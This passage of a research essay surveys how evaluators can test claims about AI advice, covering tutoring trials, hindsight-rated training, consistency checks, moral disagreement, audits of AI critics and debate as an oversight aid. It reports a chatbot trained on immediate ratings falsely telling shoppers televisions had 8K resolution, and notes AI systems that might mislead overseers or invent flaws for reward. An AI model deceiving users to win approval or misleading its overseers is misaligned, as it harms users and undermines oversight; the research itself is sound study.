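- **A larger gain.** Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design their own AI tools for 55 classes. Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations.

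The first two results are weaker evidence about AI tutors than they seem. In Tennessee, the median pupil sent Khanmigo a message on only a third of practice days, and the gains were about what the same website produces without an AI tutor. In Maryland, only about 15% of students who had access used the tool, according to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). Playtech's *AI la facultate* gives the loss as 4.12 points on a 100-point scale. If the loss fell only on users, each would have lost an average of roughly 28 points, which is hard to believe. Access might also have affected students who didn't use the tool, for example by discouraging them from visiting instructors. But the trial randomised only 30 instructors, so differences in how they teach and grade may explain part of the loss. Across all courses, the loss was smaller and was not significant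 at the usual 5% level.

None of these trials can show what happens after several years of use. In the trial by Li and colleagues, control classes received their own AI tools one term later, which left no untreated group for comparison. Few classes were observed a second or third time. The Tennessee trial ran for two years but tested a tutor that pupils largely ignored.

Short-term tests can also miss that a gain fades. In a companion experiment in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found that AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right. A week later, the benefit on a short test was small and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

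A district that waits three years for a perfect trial may learn the effect of a chatbot that nobody uses any more, because the product keeps changing. Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default before the Tennessee trial ended, and redesigned it afterwards because pupils weren't seeking its help. The Maryland tool ran on GPT-4o, which was long out of date when the results appeared in October 2026. Pupils change too. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that the exam loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025.

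There is even less evidence on prolonged use of chatbots for company. In 2025 Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so heavier use may not have been the cause. The experiment also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and its four-week results are weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

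### Rating advice after seeing how it turns out

Simulation can give an answer sooner. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the ratings that developers use in training. In ordinary RLHF, people rate advice before they know how it turned out, so the rating partly reflects their expectations. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making users too optimistic. The A/B tests before the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, since they measured whether users liked the answers.

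Hindsight simulation delays the rating until after a simulated result:

1. A shopper asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the shopper can't.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or none.
3. A model simulates the result, for example that the new television lacks the 8K resolution the shopper needed.
4. The evaluator rates the chatbot's help.

During training, a language model played both shopper and evaluator. Liang and colleagues measured the real benefit on a scale from −1 for an unsuitable purchase, through 0 for no purchase, to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Over the course of training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and the real benefit fell below zero. In one case, the resulting chatbot told a shopper considering three televisions that two had 8K resolution, when neither did. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings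 said that none of the three had it.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other:

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

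Before people learned the result, they were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. The flaw became obvious as soon as they did.

Liang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect hindsight to help even if the simulation contains errors. The simulated result doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by describing it falsely. But the simulation can still be wrong. A simulator based on what most heart doctors believed in 1985 would have shown patients on flecainide living longer, and evaluators who saw the results would have approved the drug.

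The shopping experiment avoided this difficulty because the product table already contained the result. Whether a television has 8K resolution can be checked on the day of purchase. Simulating three years with a homework chatbot requires a model of how pupils learn, which is what the district and the critic disagree about. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. An evaluator can rerun a simulation and get the same result every time, but that result demonstrates only what follows from the model's assumptions.

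### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

A critic without data or a model can still estimate the probability of a consequence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance for predictions about five years ahead.

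Some subjects are easier to predict years ahead than others. In 2023 Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-moving matters 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. An evaluator would therefore need to know whether a long-range forecast concerns one of the more predictable subjects before relying on it, and it took Tetlock's team 25 years to learn which subjects those were.

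By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as professional human forecasters, but their scores come from questions that resolve within months. No current AI system has a ten-year record. Asking one to "predict" the events of 2016 to 2026 wouldn't provide one, because its training data contain many of the answers. Researchers could train a model only on older text, but its skill might differ from that of the system the evaluator wants to rely on.

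An evaluator needs many resolved questions to judge whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. Suppose one forecaster gives a policy a 5% chance of causing a disaster within ten years, another gives it 40%, and the evaluator trusts both equally. If ten years pass without a disaster, the probability that the first forecaster was right rises only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. If the disaster happens, the probability that the second forecaster was right rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%, but by then it is too late to prevent the disaster.

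### Consequences that happen only once

A critic of the homework chatbot can demonstrate fairly easily that pupils do worse today when someone takes it away. To demonstrate that they will do worse in three years, the critic has to make an assumption, usually that the early loss lasts. Researchers can at least correct that assumption over time, because other districts will try chatbots, and each new group's exam results will improve the estimate of how early results relate to later ones. A district that made a mistake can withdraw the chatbot and do better by the next group.

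If a consequence happens only once, there are no earlier cases from which to learn that relationship, and if it is also irreversible, waiting to see the result is not an option either. In 1935 scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry released cane toads to eat the beetles damaging the crop. The entomologist Walter Froggatt soon warned that the toads might become as great a pest as the rabbit. The best evidence available pointed the other way, because sugar growers in Puerto Rico credited the same species with reducing their beetles. But in Australia the toads did little to control the beetles, spread across the north, and poisoned native predators that had no resistance to their toxin. Froggatt could not have settled the matter with a small trial in the cane fields, because a few escaped toads would have been enough to start the invasion.

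## Can a misjudgment about values be demonstrated?

Time proved Froggatt right about the toads, but no amount of waiting will settle whether a piece of advice gives the right weight to fairness, safety or cost. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a rule to decide who gets a donated kidney when it suits more than one patient. The system proposes a score:

```
score  =  expected extra years of life  +  years on the waiting list  −  5 if the patient used to drink heavily
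```

Ann never drank heavily. She would gain 12 years and has waited 2, so she scores 14. Ben, who has stopped drinking, would gain 14 years and has waited 4. He scores 13 and Ann gets the kidney, although without the deduction he would have scored 18. A critic says that the rule weighs the wrong things, which could mean any of the following:

| What the critic may mean | What could demonstrate it | Rough cost | What the evaluator has to accept |
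|---|---|---|---|
| The rule rests on a false fact | The hospital's records | Hours, if good records exist | The records allow a fair comparison |
| It breaks the hospital's own policy | Two patients who differ only in past drinking | Minutes | The critic's reading of the policy |
| The system contradicts itself | Two answers that can't both be right | Seconds per pair | The principle that links the two answers |
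| Patients don't want this rule | A survey or an organised discussion | Thousands of dollars | The right people answered the right question |
| Past drinking shouldn't count, whatever anyone wants | Disputed | Unknown | Some moral premise |

### False facts behind the rule

Suppose the system's stated reason for the deduction is that transplants fail within five years in 20% of former heavy drinkers and 10% of other patients. With about 200 past patients in each group, the hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If the failure rate is near 10% in both groups, the premise is probably false. The evaluator still has to assume that surgeons didn't give kidneys only to unusually healthy former drinkers, because that selection would hide a real difference.

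The critic can expose another error without any records. A patient's expected extra years of life should already allow for early failure of the transplant, so a further deduction for failure counts the same risk twice.

The evaluator can then correct the premise and ask the system for a new rule. If the deduction disappears, the dispute is over. If the system keeps the deduction for a different reason, for example that Ben damaged his own health, the remaining disagreement is about values.

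Such disagreements are common even when people agree on the facts. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged the same 100 dilemmas with the consequences written out. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described, with a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed much less on which action was preferable, with a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36.

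### Breaches of a written standard

If the hospital's policy allows past behaviour to count only when it affects the medical result, the critic can enter two patients who differ only in past drinking. The five-point gap between their scores demonstrates a breach, provided the records show that drinking doesn't affect the result.

Real standards are often less clear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, examined OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document about how the company's models should behave. They generated over 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its computing costs. Three AI judges, each given the full document, decided whether answers from five OpenAI models complied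 with it.

Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and kappa for all three was 0.42, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. A majority of judges found fault with all five answers for 9.7% of the requests on which the five models differed most. The figure rose to 49.4% when an objection from any one judge was enough.

If five very different answers all break a standard, the standard may be flawed. Zhang and colleagues found principles in the document that contradict each other, so a model can't obey one without breaking another. A critic who quotes only one of them can make any answer look like a breach. The hospital's board could settle what an unclear policy means, but that would be a new decision about values.

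### Answers that clash

An evaluator who has no written standard can still compare the system's answers with one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this for decisions that people can't check one at a time. In their notation, *f* is the AI system and x₁, x₂ and so on are questions:

```
P(x₁, x₂, …)  ⇒  Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)
```

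When questions are related in certain ways, the correct answers must be related in corresponding ways. For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure would prove, before the tournament starts, that at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

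Researchers looked for inconsistencies in a decision about values, whether to release a suspect on bail. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the real criminal records of 1,560 suspects and about ten altered versions of each, with more or fewer past crimes or a more or less serious charge. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

Forecasts failed much more often. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

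| Check | What consistency requires | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The forecast 100-metre world record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

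These are old models, but strong systems can fail too. Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person, occasionally gave very different evaluations of a chess position and its mirror image. These failures were rare, but a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random testing did.

A pair of clashing answers proves that at least one is wrong, but not which. In the bail cases, the right decision might be to release the suspect with either record, with neither, or only with the lighter one. If it is to release only with the lighter one, both of the model's answers are wrong. An evaluator therefore learns not to rely on the system here, but still doesn't know whether to release the suspect.

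Making a system more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Forecasters that allowed less guaranteed profit were also more accurate, and for some checks the correlation exceeded 0.9. But when the researchers adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove particular inconsistencies, it did no better on other checks or at predicting the actual events. For moral questions, nobody can measure the correlation between consistency and accuracy, because no later event reveals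 the right answer.

A moral clash also depends on a principle that people may reject. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, gave eight models 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one version of a dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend who knows how to kill it painlessly will do so only if the driver says yes. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to both "will you have your friend do it?" and "will you stop your friend?" lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Models did this in 6% to 55% of dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas likely to divide opinion, so the rates would be lower on a more ordinary set.

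Someone who cares only about what happens to the deer has to call this a contradiction. But someone who thinks causing a death is worse than allowing one, or who prefers not to interfere with other people's decisions, could answer "no" twice without confusion. The models were less likely to say "no" twice when prompted to state a moral principle first, and more likely to when prompted to answer and then argue against their answer. Stating a principle also made some models more likely to say "yes" twice, which reverses the outcome just as much.

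A system can also pass every check and still be wrong. The kidney score treats identical patients identically, but so would a score that deducted 50 points from former drinkers or gave them a bonus. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found that models and people consistently differ on almost the same question. The choice is between a patient with no history of unhealthy behaviour and one whose past drinking, smoking or drug use may have contributed to the illness. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the first patient. Most of the models chose at random instead. Models that reasoned before answering picked the first patient 9.4% of the time, and the other models did so 24.7% of the time.

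The models agreed with people that the second patient was responsible for the behaviour. But they rated it more unfair than people did to let that decide who gets the kidney (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale). The models' answers are consistent with each other, so someone who thinks they are wrong needs evidence other than a consistency check.

### What the affected people want

The same figures also count against the critic of the hospital's rule, because about two-thirds of those people would probably have given Ann the kidney. The critic could reply that most participants were educated Westerners, not patients waiting for a transplant. Their answers may also be less settled than the percentage suggests, since *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that disagreement and hesitation are widespread in such dilemmas.

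Asking the right people is moderately expensive. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) paid participants $20 an hour for sessions of about half an hour, or roughly $12,000 for 1,173 people before bonuses. A random sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. Kidney patients would be harder to recruit than members of an online panel.

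Simulated respondents are a poor substitute for real ones, though they would be cheaper. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six language models answer eight survey questions while playing 640 invented people. Their answers differed from the real population's by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-6 Sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1 mini.

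A survey also needs a way to combine different opinions. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests. Their rankings matched an AI system's reading of the Model Spec about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements were in areas such as politics and sexual content. The system's earlier training on human preferences may have raised that figure. OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged each answer separately, without weighing the wider effects of a policy.

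The same project asked people to write down what a good answer should do. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 requests, and some conflict directly. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the Islamic context. Scores based on the criteria predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60% of the time, and matched the order of the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. An evaluator can therefore say with some confidence what a group prefers on average and still be wrong about many of its members.

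Narrowing the group doesn't remove the problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found substantial differences in values within each country.

### Trained raters and the effect of discussion

Even experts can disagree widely when they rate AI responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings, but only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the responses. The rest came from differences between the raters and from measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention disorders.

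Maintainers' decisions about patches were noisy too, but much of the psychiatrists' disagreement followed a pattern. One scale measured how well a response made clear the limits of an AI system. In 163 of the 170 cases where psychiatrist A gave a 4, psychiatrist C gave a 2. In interviews, C explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

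Anyone can check in seconds whether a response contains such a reminder, so the two psychiatrists could easily agree on that, but they disagree about whether it should be necessary. Averaging their marks gives a 3, which matches neither opinion. Three raters are too few to show how common each opinion is among psychiatrists. Reliability scores also tend to be low when the responses are of similar quality.

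The researchers took no ratings before the 90-minute session, so nobody knows whether it reduced disagreement. Deliberative polls provide better evidence. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced information, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two such polls spanning 32 countries, one of them about generative AI. Discussion sometimes brought opinions closer together and sometimes drove them apart, depending on the question. Opinions consistently moved closer among people who took the survey twice without the discussion, so a narrower spread after a discussion doesn't prove that the discussion caused it.

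Discussion did change who agreed with whom. On more than nine in ten questions, it reordered people's opinions more than retaking the survey did. In a third event with 116 groups, Goyal and colleagues found that groups moved further towards a position when its supporters gave good justifications, but new information had no comparable effect. This suggests people respond to reasons, although the study didn't assign justifications at random.

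A discussion can improve without its conclusion becoming more correct. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, groups whose members first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked reflective questions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on discussion quality. The score is based on qualities such as justified claims and respect for counterarguments, so two groups could both score well and recommend opposite rules for kidneys.

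Deliberation can therefore establish what informed people in a particular group would choose from particular options. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the organisers usually fix those options in advance, so an omission from their list can distort the result. Even if the poll were perfect, the critic could still argue that the majority is being unfair to people like Ben.

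### Disagreement about the standard itself

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes conflicts that an appeal to facts can't resolve because people disagree about which facts matter. The hospital may face such a conflict if everyone accepts the same medical facts, reads the policy the same way and knows what patients want. Whether anyone can still be mistaken depends on what moral judgments are, and philosophers disagree about that.

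Moral realists think that some moral answers are correct whatever people believe or want. If they are right, the deduction could be a mistake even if the hospital, its patients and the AI system all approve of it, and even if nobody can ever show that it is one. The Chomp player's losing move was also a mistake that nobody could correct, but a short proof showed that a better move existed. Realists have no comparable proof that would convince someone who thinks past drinking should count.

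Realists can reply that every demonstration needs some common ground, since a failing test won't convince someone who rejects the program's specification. That's fair, but people usually agree on what a checkout program should charge, while the psychiatrists disagreed about the standard they were applying. Realists could also look for convergence. If people with different starting points kept arriving at the same answer as they learned more, that would be some evidence of a shared truth. The deliberative polls didn't show steady convergence, though a few sessions of discussion are a weak test.

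Relativists hold that a moral judgment is right or wrong only relative to a standpoint, such as the values of a person or a society. Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever follows from a suitable standpoint or procedure. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On either view, the critic can demonstrate an error by stating the standpoint and showing that the deduction conflicts with it. This may convince a committee that believes in equal treatment regardless of past conduct, but it gives a committee that believes people should bear the consequences of their choices no reason to change its decision. Hosseini and colleagues interpret the difference between models and people in much the same way, without claiming that either side is right.

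Christine Korsgaard, a constructivist, argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. If that argument worked, a critic could show any opponent a contradiction in their own commitments. But other philosophers dispute its steps, and it is unclear what it implies about a five-point deduction. Sharon Street, also a constructivist, thinks that no particular values follow from the mere fact of valuing something, and she accepts that a person with horrible but perfectly coherent values might be making no mistake.

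People can use reflective equilibrium without choosing between these theories. In this method, they adjust general principles and judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955 for rules of inference. People justify a rule by showing that it fits the inferences they accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the method to justice and named it in 1971. In the wider version that *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes, people can also revise background theories.

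The critic could use it on the hospital's committee like this:

1. The committee states the principle behind the deduction, that patients whose own choices contributed to their kidney failure should have lower priority.
2. The critic describes a woman who gave one kidney to her brother and whose other kidney later failed. Her choice also contributed to her need for a transplant.
3. The committee finds it absurd to deduct points from her. (The US transplant system gives such donors extra priority.)
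4. It changes the principle so that only blameworthy choices count.
5. The critic describes a man who drank heavily but had no way of knowing that this could damage his kidneys.

People may now reach different conclusions. In the kidney study, people's ratings of a patient's responsibility hardly depended on whether the patient could have known the risk, while the models' ratings fell sharply when the patient couldn't. Some committee members might therefore excuse the man and others might not, and each could reach a coherent set of beliefs. *Justice After Identity* warns that a single moderate answer from an AI system can hide such clusters of incompatible values. It also suggests that AI systems could generate counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgments, which would make step 2 quick and easy.

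Critics object that the method can make people's prejudices consistent without correcting them. People who have always despised drinkers could reach equilibrium and still keep the deduction. Defenders answer that the wider version requires such people to consider rival theories and evidence about, for example, how addiction works. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a different kind of support by linking greater coherence in language models to greater accuracy, but researchers can measure accuracy only where they can independently tell which answers are true.

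The kidney donor case is a demonstration for anyone who accepts the committee's first principle and also refuses to penalise her. It shows that they must give up one or the other, but not which. A committee member who is willing to deduct her points can keep the principle without contradiction. The critic can look for a case that this member finds harder to accept, but there may not be one.

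## What should an evaluator do when no demonstration is available?

Evaluators often have to act on an allegation that nobody has demonstrated. A hospital, for example, has to give a donated kidney to someone, even if no argument ever settles whether past drinking should affect who gets it. Evaluators can fix the alleged flaw, ignore it, or seek a demonstration if one is possible.

### When a demonstration is worth its price

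Suppose a critic says that an AI-written payroll system will need rewriting as soon as the company opens an office abroad. The evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the critic is right (*p*). If the critic is right and nobody acts, the company will lose £100,000 (*L*). Reorganising the system now would cost £40,000 (*F*). For a price *C*, agents could test the claim by adding a foreign office to a copy of the system.

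| Choice | Expected cost, in thousands of pounds |
|---|---|
| Fix the system at once | 40 |
| Ignore the critic | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Test first, and fix only if the flaw is real | *C* + 0.3 × 40 = *C* + 12 |

Compared with ignoring the critic, fixing at once loses £10,000 on average, while testing first gains £18,000 minus the price of the test. The demonstration is therefore worth up to £18,000. In general, if a fix costs less than the flaw would:

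```
value of a demonstration  =  min(F, pL) − pF
```

With these costs, the value peaks at £24,000 when *p* is 40%, where fixing and ignoring cost the same. It falls to £3,000 at 5% and £4,000 at 90%, because the result would seldom change the decision.

The formula assumes that the test always gives the right answer. If the agents would miss a real flaw half the time, the test is worth only £9,000. If the flaw could also cost £10 million, the same test is worth nothing, because the evaluator would fix the system whatever the agents found. After a failed search, the chance that the flaw is real would still be about 18%, and at those stakes a fix is worth its cost whenever that chance is above 0.4%.

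If a demonstration is impossible or too expensive, the evaluator must compare *pL* with *F*. Fixing the payroll system is worthwhile if *p* is above 40%, so a better estimate of *p* can change the decision.

### Auditing a critic at random

The evaluator can estimate *p* from the critic's record. It picks some of the critic's allegations at random, makes a full effort to turn each one into a demonstration, and uses the share that prove real as the probability for the rest.

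Suppose the critic makes 200 allegations about the company's software, each with the same stakes as the payroll claim, and that turning one into a demonstration costs £30,000. No single demonstration is worth that much, but the evaluator pays £600,000 to demonstrate 20 of them, and 12 prove real. Fixing those 12 saves 12 × £60,000 = £720,000, which already covers the cost of the audit. The estimate of *p* for the other 180 rises to 60%, and fixing them saves an average of £20,000 each, or £3.6 million in total. With a sample of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%, but even the low end is close to the break-even point. If only six had proved real, the audit would have lost £240,000 and left the decision about the other 180 unchanged.

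The critic must not know which allegations the evaluator will check, or it could be careful with only those. Audits can also discourage a critic from inventing flaws if developers use the results in training. Suppose an allegation earns one point unless an audit refutes it, and the evaluator audits one in ten. The penalty for a refuted allegation must then be more than nine points, or the critic still gains on average by inventing flaws.

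A record is more useful if it shows how sure the critic was each time. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences with known answers. It was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where it was least confident. Majority votes by human raters were right on 71.3% of those 280. Using the majority votes for those 280 and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. An evaluator with little time could likewise concentrate on the allegations the critic is least sure about.

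The main weakness of audits is that they can sample only allegations that someone can turn into demonstrations. If 80 of the 200 allegations concern flaws that can't be demonstrated, the 60% hit rate comes entirely from the other 120. If only 25% of the 80 are real, an evaluator who trusted the 60% figure and fixed all 80 would lose £1.2 million.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) describes a partial check for a similar problem. If people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an AI system on level 1 and test it on level 2 to help estimate how well it would do on level 3. An auditor could similarly compare hit rates for flaws that take an hour, a day and a week to turn into demonstrations. If the rate falls from 80% to 60% to 40%, it would be rash to expect 60% for flaws that nobody can demonstrate. Carlsmith notes that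 this kind of evidence fails if the AI system is deliberately misleading people about how it will behave elsewhere.

Honest systems can fail this way too. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies methods for getting true answers out of language models on questions that people can't check. Some learn from easy questions with known answers, and others use no known answers. When the researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, many methods assigned at least as much confidence to their answers on the opinions as to those on the mathematics. One marked every politically liberal answer as correct. The mixture was artificial, but a user without an answer key would have had no warning.

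### Testing critics on finished research

An evaluator can also test a critic on research whose outcome the evaluator knows and the critic doesn't. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use the system to reproduce them.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tried something similar with AI research. Its test consists of 1,585 pairs of ideas from papers published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised which idea worked better. After further training and with a tool for finding papers, the model picked the better idea in 64.4% of pairs about language processing. Human experts did so in 48.9%, no better than guessing. On unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

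An accuracy of 64% is modest, but it can be enough to change a decision. If a critic that accurate says that the payroll system is flawed, Bayes' rule gives:

```
p  =  0.3 × 0.644 / (0.3 × 0.644 + 0.7 × 0.356)  ≈  44%
```

That is just above the 40% at which fixing becomes worthwhile. The calculation assumes that the critic is as accurate about payroll systems as about research ideas, and as good at recognising sound work as flawed work.

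Such tests go out of date, because the next model's training data will include the results. They can also repeat errors in their sources. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models to forecast as well as or better than leading models, but it took its outcomes from public leaderboards, which may contain mistakes.

The evaluator's choice of which results to hide also matters. The LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* discusses a test that hides claims from finished safety papers and asks models to supply them. For one paper, five of the seven hidden claims concerned a single case study that even a well-read researcher might not have thought of. A low score on such a paper may reflect the choice of claims more than the model's ability.

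When a critic says a question isn't worth studying, finishing the research can't show whether the critic is right, because no experimental result settles that. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, therefore compared models with experts. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals. Before discussing their scores, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After they discussed their scores in pairs, their agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49% across all judgments. It rose only for judgments made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%.

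The final test keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one confident researcher saw a large difference. Other researchers' scores matched that preference about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Because the test measures agreement with experts, a critic could fail it by being right where they are wrong. The test also leaves out the cases that divided experts, so a critic could pass it and still be unreliable on the allegations where an evaluator most needs help.

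### Can evaluators learn enough to judge for themselves?

An evaluator can try to learn enough about the subject to judge the allegation directly, instead of relying on the critic's record. AI systems can teach the subject, but their teaching may make people more confident without making them more accurate.

In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answers. When they also saw its explanations, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people accepted an AI system's answers more often when it explained them than when they had only the source document. But explanations made no difference to people's confidence in the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*.

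How much an explanation helps also depends on what the reader already knows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who couldn't solve a problem judged an AI system's answer more accurately when they saw an explanation. People who immediately knew the answer were most accurate when they saw only the solution.

Hearing both sides seems to work better than hearing one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and in others a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known topics in science and technology.

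| Experiment | Type of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The averages for single advisers combine large changes in both directions. In the COVID-19 experiment, 74.7% of judges who started out wrong switched to the correct answer when the adviser was right, but only 49.3% of judges who started out right kept their answer when the adviser was wrong. Among judges with mainstream beliefs who stayed wrong throughout, confidence rose about twice as much with a single adviser as with a debate.

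The larger gain from debate in the table warrants some caution. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, so accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only moderately above it. Accuracy on a related question that the debate hadn't covered was 58.4%, which could be due to chance. Participants may therefore have learned which side had won without learning much about the subject.

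Their verdicts were more often correct when they were confident, though. People who had read a debate on the question they were judging gave correct verdicts 61.3% of the time. Among the 27.6% of those verdicts given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were correct. An evaluator could act on such confident verdicts and save money for demonstrations of the less certain ones. Combining several people's independent votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

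A debater can also win over judges with style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches using jargon, padding, logical fallacies or heavy emphasis on its opening claims. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. Speaking order mattered more. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

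The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have a weaker effect. However, an AI system trained to win debates might discover stronger tricks. Participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. They may just have been more careful readers, but asking evaluators which piece of evidence supports their verdict would take little effort.

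A weaker AI evaluator may not get the same benefit from debate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy changed little for most other models when the researchers hadn't instructed them to hold particular beliefs.

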